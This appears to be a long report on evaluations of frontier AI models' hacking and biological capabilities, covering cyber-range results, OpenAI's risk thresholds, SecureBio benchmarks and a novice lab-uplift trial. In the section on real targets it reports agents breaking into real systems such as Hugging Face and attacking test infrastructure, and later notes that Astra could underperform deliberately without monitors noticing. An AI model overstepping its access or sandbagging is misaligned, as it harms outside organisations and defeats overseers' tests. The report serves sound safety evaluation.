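By spring 2026, AISI's tasks, like METR's old suite, had become too short to measure the best models, even with the limit. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and the longest was 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had just shown to testers, solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five, and solved the sixth too once AISI lifted the limit. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

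The 4.7-month figure describes the past fairly reliably. Leaving out any one model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for software over the same period give 4.2 months. But AISI's estimate had fallen from eight months to 4.7 in a single winter, and a 2026 forecast based on November's eight-month figure would have been wrong within weeks.

### Attacks on whole networks

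A time horizon is measured on separate puzzles, but an attacker who wants a company's data has to get through many machines in succession. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested models on attacks with many steps, using two cyber ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to the network and no one tries to stop it.

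With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. The best single run by any of the seven models reached step 22, which covers only about six of the 14 hours an expert would need for all 32, because the remaining steps take longer. On the industrial range, which was harder, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got past the third.

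The gain of up to 59% from raising the budget to 100 million tokens comes from the same study. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. If Opus 4.6 had gained the full 59%, its average would have risen from 9.8 steps to 15.6. Successive models had added less than half a step per month over the study's 18 months, so the extra tokens would have matched about a year of progress from new models.

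The Lyptus results are similar. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Five times as many tokens thus lengthened the horizon by 1.8 doublings, equal to ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate of one doubling every 5.7 months. If that rate continues from February 2026, the horizon reaches a working month of 167 hours in November 2028 starting from 3.1 hours, or in January 2028 starting from 10.5 hours.

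An attacker needs no special skill to have a model use more tokens, only a higher token limit and a longer wait. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run in late 2026 cost an average of about $2.30 per million tokens, so 100 million tokens cost around $230. Before models could do long tasks, an organised group that wanted to do more had to hire skilled people. Now it can get some of the same progress by paying for tokens, and so can a novice with a few hundred dollars.

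Spending more is a limited substitute for a better model, though, because each further gain of the same size costs ten times as much as the last. If Opus 4.6 kept gaining 5.8 steps per tenfold increase in tokens beyond the data, it would need nearly 70 billion tokens, or about $155,000 at the same price, to average all 32 steps. Within months, newer models were finishing the range on no more than 100 million tokens. An attacker who can wait usually does better to use the next model, but one with more money can get part of its ability early by spending more on the current one.

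If a model fails a safety test with a budget of 10 million tokens, the developer has learned only that the ability costs more than about $20. The same model may pass the test a year later because tokens have become cheaper or someone buys more of them.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the test range The Last Ones. According to gentic.news, it succeeded in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 soon succeeded in two of ten. On AISI's expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, and the earlier GPT-5.4 52.4%. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts, and 26% to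 88% for six.

Whether Mythos Preview was overhyped depends on which claim is meant. A sceptic can point out that The Last Ones is a small network with weak security and nobody defending it, that the model started inside, and that most of the first attempts still failed. If a rival's general-purpose model could do as well within weeks, Mythos Preview's ability was also hardly unique.

Sceptics are right about the weak defences, and AISI itself said that its results don't show how models would do against defended systems. But every model faced the same weak defences, and until then none had got beyond step 22. GPT-5.5's result suggests that hacking ability had jumped in general, rather than that Anthropic had built something unique. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI drew the same conclusion, since the gains were evidently not limited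 to one family of models. Later tests have supported this. The sceptics' best remaining argument was that models would do worse against a properly secured network, and AISI spent five months building one.

### A hardened network

The Zero Energy range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) checked the design. The network follows many recommended security practices, and its machines run automatic protection. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had taken over the network.

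*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 74%, so this is much firmer evidence than three successes in ten. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, had expected models to take much longer to beat the test.

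The models had a goal, control of the research part of the network, but no hints about how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The cost of the same attack thus fell by 61% between two models that OpenAI released about two and a half months apart. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

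Several things made the range easier to attack than a well-run company's network. No person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to alerts. One of the standard Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking in from outside. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies now rely on. This didn't necessarily make it easier to attack, because cloud services and old equipment built up over years give an attacker more places to look.

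Other conditions held the models back. The institute didn't use the best supporting software or the largest budget it could have, and no human guided the attack. It also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but a skilled group could presumably do better with GPT-6.2 Astra than the model did alone.

AISI expects to run other companies' models on Zero Energy, but it is not yet clear whether the newest Claude and Gemini models can match Astra there. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither completed the institute's hardest range, presumably Zero Energy. Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model, so these results are weak evidence of what Anthropic's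 best model could do in December.

### Flaws in real software

Ranges test whether a model can get through a network. Other tests use software that people run, and gains on these since mid-2026 have been large but less complete than on ranges. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and a mobile device.

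Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are a poor guide to how well a model will do. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular saw no successes on the Elite challenges, but the label is not a reliable sign that models will solve those last.

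OpenAI seems to have been right to distrust Astra's perfect score on the public test of exploit writing. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on that test. On OpenAI's replacement, which uses 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, Astra scored 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%. The public test made both models look better than they were and closer in ability, with Astra scoring 1.3 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol instead of 3.4 times. Some of the drop in scores may be because the newer flaws are harder to exploit.

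In November OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra specialised for security work, at first only to a few approved customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a tool for finding and checking exploitable flaws within limits that researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that it produced working exploits for 948 of 1,724 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, while GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166. The same article reports that it found 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high in severity.

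How much did the specialised training add? On ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a specified flaw, OpenAI's models scored as follows:

| Generation | General model | Security version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 30.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 | 42.4% | 48.5% |

The general model scored 12 points higher in the second generation than in the first, while tuning for security added two points in the first generation and six in the second. Most of the ability therefore comes with the general model. A developer that makes a model better at programming also makes it better at hacking, even without training a security version, so forecasts of general capability are somewhat useful for forecasting hacking ability. In OpenAI's comparison, two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, scored 30.4% and 22.0%, close to or below GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison includes no Gemini model, and a developer's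 own comparison is not the best source on its rivals' performance.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's decisions about its cyber thresholds can be dated closely.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3 Codex | First model treated as High | "Treated as" leaves open whether OpenAI had shown the ability |
| March | GPT-5.4 | First general-purpose model released with safeguards for High | As for GPT-5.3 Codex |
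| 7 August | Astra, in development | Critical not ruled out | A few days of internal tests, and experts' assessments |
| 1 September | Astra | Critical | New exploit tests, and expert-led work on a hardened browser and operating system |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical (GPT-5.6 Cyber was High) | OpenAI's own tests, including those on Linux and Firefox |
| Mid-November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical at launch | OpenAI's assessment, which the Zero Energy result later supported |

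The February date comes from OpenAI, and AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* identifies the two models of early 2026. The first model that OpenAI believed to be Critical came less than seven months after the first treated as High. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra two days after the announcement.

Anthropic has no comparable dates because its policy has never set a definite cyber threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on real-world harm, which none of these tests measures.

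Outside testers don't entirely agree about Astra. Irregular concluded that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", and ran its browser test with an important layer of protection switched off. But OpenAI's experts saw Astra break completely through a hardened browser. The results most likely differ because the methods did. OpenAI describes its assessment as led by experts, who can choose promising targets and give a model every chance to succeed, while Irregular ran a fixed set of challenges. If so, Irregular's result is closer to what Astra does by itself on an arbitrary target, and OpenAI's is closer to what a skilled team could do with it.

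A model can also qualify as Critical by carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is close to a direct test of this, and AISI judged that the results support OpenAI's rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers can still disagree if they think a "hardened" target must have human defenders. For practical purposes the rating looks right, and a clearer demonstration would have to come from a real attack.

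### Defenders, stealth and real targets

An active defender can stop an attack that would otherwise succeed. Suppose a model never fails at any of an attack's 32 steps, but each step has a 2% chance of raising an alert that ends the attack. The model would complete the attack 52% of the time, or 19% of the time if the chance of an alert were 5% per step. As late as July 2026, AISI noted that its early ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert.

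GPT-6 Astra also hardly improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in stealth. It scored 52% on Irregular's tasks on avoiding detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its scores rose on Irregular's other tasks, except for the Elite challenges, where both models scored zero. We would expect this pattern if models improve fastest at what a program can easily check. However, this is only one comparison, and developers could build detection software into training.

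A few researchers have tested models against defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on networks with and without an AI defender. Without one, the attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time, depending on the network. When Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military network, it lost none of 15 machines. On a company network, its defense was less effective, but the attackers took 45% fewer machines and needed three times as long. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, models completed a fair share of realistic tasks, but their results varied a lot from run to run. They also struggled with long chains of steps and left warning signs when facing defenses.

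Both studies are from the first half of 2026, before Astra. They show that defenders greatly affected how well the models of that time performed, though the effect varied widely between networks. It is uncertain how much of this applies to Astra. Its median run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours, which gives an alert security team ample time to notice something. A firm whose only IT employee works office hours is less likely to notice. For many small organisations, a range with automatic protection and nobody watching is a fairly realistic test.

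Some of the evidence on real targets comes from accidents in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on ExploitGym. AISI also had an incident in which agents took action against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests until about the beginning of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

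Nobody chose these targets as a sample, so the incidents can't be used to estimate a success rate. They do show that a model can break into a real organisation without the kind of ability that Zero Energy requires, because many organisations have weaknesses that are easier to exploit. They also make test scores harder to interpret, since a model may attack the systems that run a test instead of doing the task. When OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident with its hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

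AISI has also tested models on a copy of one of its own working systems, with the same detection software as the original. Every model found weaknesses worth fixing. Because AISI was testing its own system, it could fix them before an attacker found them.

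## Tests of biological and chemical ability

A hacking test can end with a working exploit or a captured network, but testers will not carry out a biological attack to see whether a model helps. Instead, they test knowledge, troubleshooting, protocols, design and simulated laboratory work separately. The best models now beat experts on most of the question-and-answer tests but still fall short on design.

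### What a model has to do

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Virologists who had or were working towards doctorates wrote its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. An answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, reports that 36 virologists scored 22% on average.

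All-or-nothing marking makes gaps in knowledge look wider than they are. If a question has six statements and someone judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently, they get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.225). At 92% per statement, they get it right about 61% of the time, roughly the score of the newest models.

SecureBio has similar tests on human pathogens (HPCT) and molecular biology (MBCT), and another, World-Class Biology (WCB), on facts that only a handful of specialists know. OpenAI uses the VCT questions and three other sets. In ProtocolQA, the model is given a well-known published protocol with a serious error added, along with a description of what went wrong, and must suggest a fix. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses protocols that scientists wrote from their own practice and that are not online. The third set tests tacit knowledge,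 which people usually learn only by working in a field or trying a procedure themselves.

Other tests give the model tools and a long task. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, the model rebuilds a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers. Another test measures whether the model can get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in reading raw laboratory data. OpenAI said it created them because older benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may be less ambiguous than what people see in the lab.

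### Above the experts, and rising slowly

In April 2026, SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5, and the model scored higher than every human expert on these question sets. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found the same for the next model. Since then, the human scores have not helped distinguish new models from one another.

The table gives SecureBio's results for three OpenAI models. The newest model's figures come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which doesn't give exact scores for every test.

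| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 54% | 57.8% | about 61% |
| HPCT | 66.5% | 65.9% | slightly higher |
| WCB | 67.6% | 61.6% | lower |
| Evading DNA-order checks, safeguards removed | 72.6% | 72.8% | 69.8% |

SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed and didn't amount to a distinct step in biological capability, and the scores support this. A three-point gain on the VCT is about ten questions. Four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra ranged from about 59% to 62%, so the variants differ from each other as much as the model differs from its predecessor. On niche knowledge, GPT-6.2 Astra is less than three points above GPT-5.5 and may be below it.

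GPT-6 Astra solved 38% of Irregular's hacking challenges, up from 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the VCT score rose by four points. Part of the difference may be that models improve faster at work that a program can check. The tests may also contribute, since a question set may have no questions left that earlier models got wrong and a better model would get right. OpenAI suspects that this has happened with the tacit-knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench, and may retire both. The top VCT scores are close together, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the lead.

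### Three ways to count a refusal

Models refuse some of these questions because the answers could help an attacker. Testers can count a refusal as a failure, leave it out of the score, or count it as a success. SecureBio leaves refusals out. OpenAI reports one score that counts refusals as failures and another that counts them as successes, and it treats the second as an upper bound. For GPT-6 Astra, the middle column below is calculated from the columns on either side of it.

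| Test | Expert mark | Refusals fail | Refusals left out | Refusals succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT questions | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

The choice of how to count refusals matters most for tacit knowledge, where it determines whether Astra passes. Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions and got 38 of the other 44 right. Leaving out refusals overstates a model's ability if it refuses the most dangerous questions and those are also the hardest. Counting refusals as successes can make a more cautious model look more capable, and OpenAI attributes some large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores mostly to this effect. Testing a version trained without refusals avoids the problem.

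Astra falls short of the expert mark only on ProtocolQA, which uses well-known published protocols that might seem easier for models than private ones. The marks are rough because OpenAI set each at the 80th percentile of a small group of scientists, 19 for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. With 12 people, the mark depends on the scores of the best two or three.

### Design, ideas and simulated laboratory work

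A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or complete the whole production cycle on its own. OpenAI considers inventive ideas and the design of new pathogens to be among the main bottlenecks. It tests design indirectly by having models predict laboratory results for harmless stand-ins, mostly from unpublished data.

| Prediction task | Measure | Mark for concern | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
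|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy carrier work | Rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | Variance explained (R²) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| How viral and host proteins interact | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Forecasts of when models will reach these marks depend heavily on the task. Two more gains like Astra's would reach the mark for the human protein, while interactions with host proteins would require 15. There was no gain on the gene-therapy task from which to project.

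In another task, models forecast which mutations will arise as a virus that infects bacteria evolves alongside its host. The score is a negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigned more probability to the mutations that arose. Astra scored 12.58, against a threshold of 9.40. If this is an average in natural logarithms, as is usual, Astra gave those mutations about a twenty-fourth of the probability needed to meet the threshold (e^3.18 ≈ 24).

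All four marks are preliminary. OpenAI based the gene-therapy mark on advice from experts inside and outside the company. It set the other three after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says they were difficult to choose. Reaching them would show only that a model predicts certain results well, which is a lesser ability than designing a pathogen.

Low scores can be misleading too. In a design test that OpenAI has retired, a model had to find which of five proteins binds to a target. Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%, whereas naming one protein at random would have scored 20%. OpenAI hadn't told the models that exactly one protein binds, but some interim versions worked it out, and a label left in the test environment revealed this.

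In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by its models bind to five targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that 35 of the 322 small proteins tested were successful, and adds that specialist tools still handled key steps. This doesn't conflict with Astra's 0%, because picking one binder from five lookalikes is a different task from designing many candidates and testing them. But anyone who took Astra's score to mean an inability to do useful protein design would have been wrong within three months. Designing proteins that bind to human targets is ordinary drug research, and the result doesn't show that a model can design a weapon.

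Models also do badly at some tasks that free tools do well. In another retired test, Astra's DNA designs beat those of a free program only 11% of the time, so someone able to use that program would have gained little from asking Astra for a design. OpenAI dropped the test because its answer key was another model's predictions, and a high score might only have shown that Astra could imitate that model's mistakes.

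To test the inventive part of the work, OpenAI had two leading experts in pandemic science try to get new threat ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, according to its account quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". They used short, open prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. The exercise is weaker evidence about expert attackers, who could steer the model and recognise a promising answer among poor ones. The Critical level concerns these experts.

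Some evidence suggests that models already help experts. SecureBio's scientists reported that GPT-5.6 Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", meaning work with both legitimate and harmful uses, though they still had to supply judgement the model lacked. This was their impression from working with the model, without a comparison group, and it falls well short of showing that experts could build something new and dangerous.

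Turner also describes three exploratory tests in the GPT-6.2 card:

- A model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. So few results can reveal only large differences between models.
- A model develops new methods for computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty separately.
- In a simulation by Sequitur Research, a model works through what would be several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms. It designs the experiment, operates instruments, recovers from mistakes and interprets the data, and nobody steers it once it has started.

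The simulation comes closest to OpenAI's idea of a model that needs no human in the laboratory. It assumes an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few attackers have. OpenAI hasn't yet decided what result would be worrying.

### Sixteen months at High

| Date | Model | Decision on biological and chemical risk |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A new Claude model | Anthropic switches on stronger safeguards as a precaution |
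| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treats it as High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5's reasoning version | Treated as High |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Treated as High, not Critical |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High |

The *ChatGPT agent System Card* records OpenAI's first High rating. OpenAI said then that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It gave the same precautionary rating to GPT-5 and, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), to all three models in that family. The rating was still precautionary fourteen months after the first decision. Astra passed three of the four High-level tests, but OpenAI acknowledged that laboratory trials with people might still change its conclusion.

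OpenAI's rating of its models' cybersecurity ability rose from High to Critical in under seven months, while its biology rating has stayed at High for sixteen months. OpenAI also rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 trained further for biology, as High and below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) applies the same four design tests to that model's successor.

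The ratings also cover chemical weapons, but OpenAI concentrates on biology because the possible harm is greater, and it uses the biological results to rate the whole category. A High rating is therefore weak evidence about chemical weapons, which require different materials and skills from biological ones.

A workshop of 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders helped OpenAI settle on five bottlenecks: ideas, design, help at the bench, help with operations, and laboratory automation. A model could meet the definition of Critical through either expert help or full automation. For expert help, the evidence might be that models pass the design marks on fresh data and that specialists get credible new threat ideas they couldn't have reached otherwise. For full automation, a model would have to take a harmless stand-in through the complete production cycle on real equipment, with no one correcting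 it. OpenAI would probably act before having all this evidence, since it rated earlier models High without proof that they helped novices.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for the High and Critical levels. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that results slipped slightly on the High-level tests and improved a little overall on the Critical-level tests. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating but isn't sure, partly because a model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without its monitors noticing. That doesn't show that Astra did so in the biology tests, but it makes a low design score somewhat less reassuring.

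### Why biology lacks a comparable time horizon

These assessments report percentages and correlations, while the hacking studies report time horizons. METR's method for estimating time horizons needs tasks that take people from seconds to days, a human completion time for each, and a program that can mark the results. The VCT contains only single questions, so a rise from 54% to 61% would mean that models answer more questions of the same kind. It would not show whether they could manage a month-long project.

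The length of a laboratory task is also hard to define. A two-week experiment might need six hours of a person's attention, with cells growing for the rest. A model can skip the waiting in a simulation, but an attacker would still have to wait for the cells to grow. The task is 6 or 336 hours long, depending on whether the waiting counts, a difference of 5.8 doublings. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI measured for hacking, this choice alone would move a forecast by more than two years.

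The time-horizon method would suit computational biology better. On ReproBAIT, OpenAI reports that Astra without safeguards reached 83% of the published tools' performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. SecureBio had earlier measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 82%, so the size of the gain depends on which version and tasks are compared. GPT-6.2 Astra reached between 78% and 107%, depending on the task. Researchers could calculate a time horizon by timing people on many such tasks, but it would largely measure programming ability.

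The VCT score rose by about seven points in under five months. At that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029, though flawed questions would probably stop the rise earlier. No developer defines a threshold as a perfect VCT score, so extending the trend doesn't show when a model will cross one.

### How far a score is from a risk

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of the field by a data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefence. It focuses on the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

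Two models could get the same high score on a question set that barely tests the hardest stages of creating a biological threat, yet help a novice by very different amounts. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions cover five stages. Suppose, as an invented example, that a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each one, and so about a 3% chance of getting through all five. A model that raises the chance at one stage to 90% raises the overall chance to less than 6%, while one that raises it to 90% at every stage raises the overall chance to 59%.

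A test question also includes information that a novice would have to gather. Its writer has already noticed that the experiment failed, recorded the relevant details and, in the VCT, listed the possible explanations. A novice may miss a clue that an expert would have put in the question, and even with a correct answer must still do the lab work by hand. Trials with human participants measure these difficulties more directly.

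Refusals can leave ordinary users with far less help than a model's test scores suggest. When Turner had AI agents check the facts in the review, nearly every model tried refused at some point because of the subject, and the professor gave up and proofread by hand. A determined attacker might get further.

Benchmarks are more useful as early warning. If a model can't solve a well-described laboratory problem, it is unlikely to be much help to someone facing a badly described one. A low score on a necessary skill is therefore more informative than a high score, provided the testers drew out the model's full ability. The VCT and similar tests are now of little use for this with the best models, which all pass them. Models still fail the design tests, so those can still give a warning.

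Tests can also quickly catch faults in a particular release. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. With the separate biological filters off, an early version had refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks on DNA orders, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, but the fault would have helped anyone who got past the filters. A laboratory trial with human participants could hardly have found it in the 22 days between SecureBio's first access and the model's release.

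## Experiments that compare people with and without AI

In an uplift trial, researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, set everyone the same task and count how many succeed. Unlike a benchmark, this also tests whether a novice can use a model's answers. The largest such trial in a real laboratory found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025. A later study of its records suggests that newer models would help more.

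### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so the trial came closer to measuring what the models are capable of than how much help an ordinary user could get from them.

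Participants had up to 156 hours over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory but had no teachers or written protocols. Staff told them the goal of each task, but they had to work out the method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

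The researchers' preregistered main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with the internet alone completed all three, as did four of the 77 with AI. The percentages for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the ratios come from the paper.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% range) |
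|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA (extra task) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

AI came closest to showing a clear benefit in the task of keeping cells alive. AI users succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of AI users succeeded, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers tested several tasks and two sets of participants without correcting for the number of tests, so one such result by chance wouldn't be very surprising.

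The same few people tended to succeed at every task. Participants had to succeed with the cells before starting on the virus, so anyone who succeeded with both the DNA and the virus had completed all three tasks. If success with the DNA had been unrelated to success with the virus, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the AI group would have done so. The actual share was about three times as high in the internet group and twice as high in the AI group. People who did better on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed with the cells, but heavier use of the models made no measurable difference. An attacker with the patience and talent to get far may therefore resemble the nine people who completed all three tasks more than the average participant, and the trial provides almost no evidence about how much AI helps such people.

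### How much uplift nine successes can hide

One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups' success rates almost equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for its lead to be significant by the trial's own statistical test. That would have been a success rate of 17%, or 2.6 times the internet group's. The 95% range for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by 2.6.

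Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial expecting 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Success rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would probably have missed a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people tried.

The trial rules out the 21-percentage-point improvement it was planned around. The 95% range runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, so mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. The trial also measured how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Given a laboratory and eight weeks, about one in fifteen completed the core tasks using only the internet.

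The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in skill between people and treats the effect of AI as similar, but not identical, across tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

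The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of these steps, the share of participants who got that far was larger with AI than without it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four. A group with an early lead will therefore tend to stay ahead at the later steps without further help from AI. Still, getting started is an obstacle for novices, and AI users seem to have got past it more often. Together, the results fit a modest benefit from AI better than no benefit.

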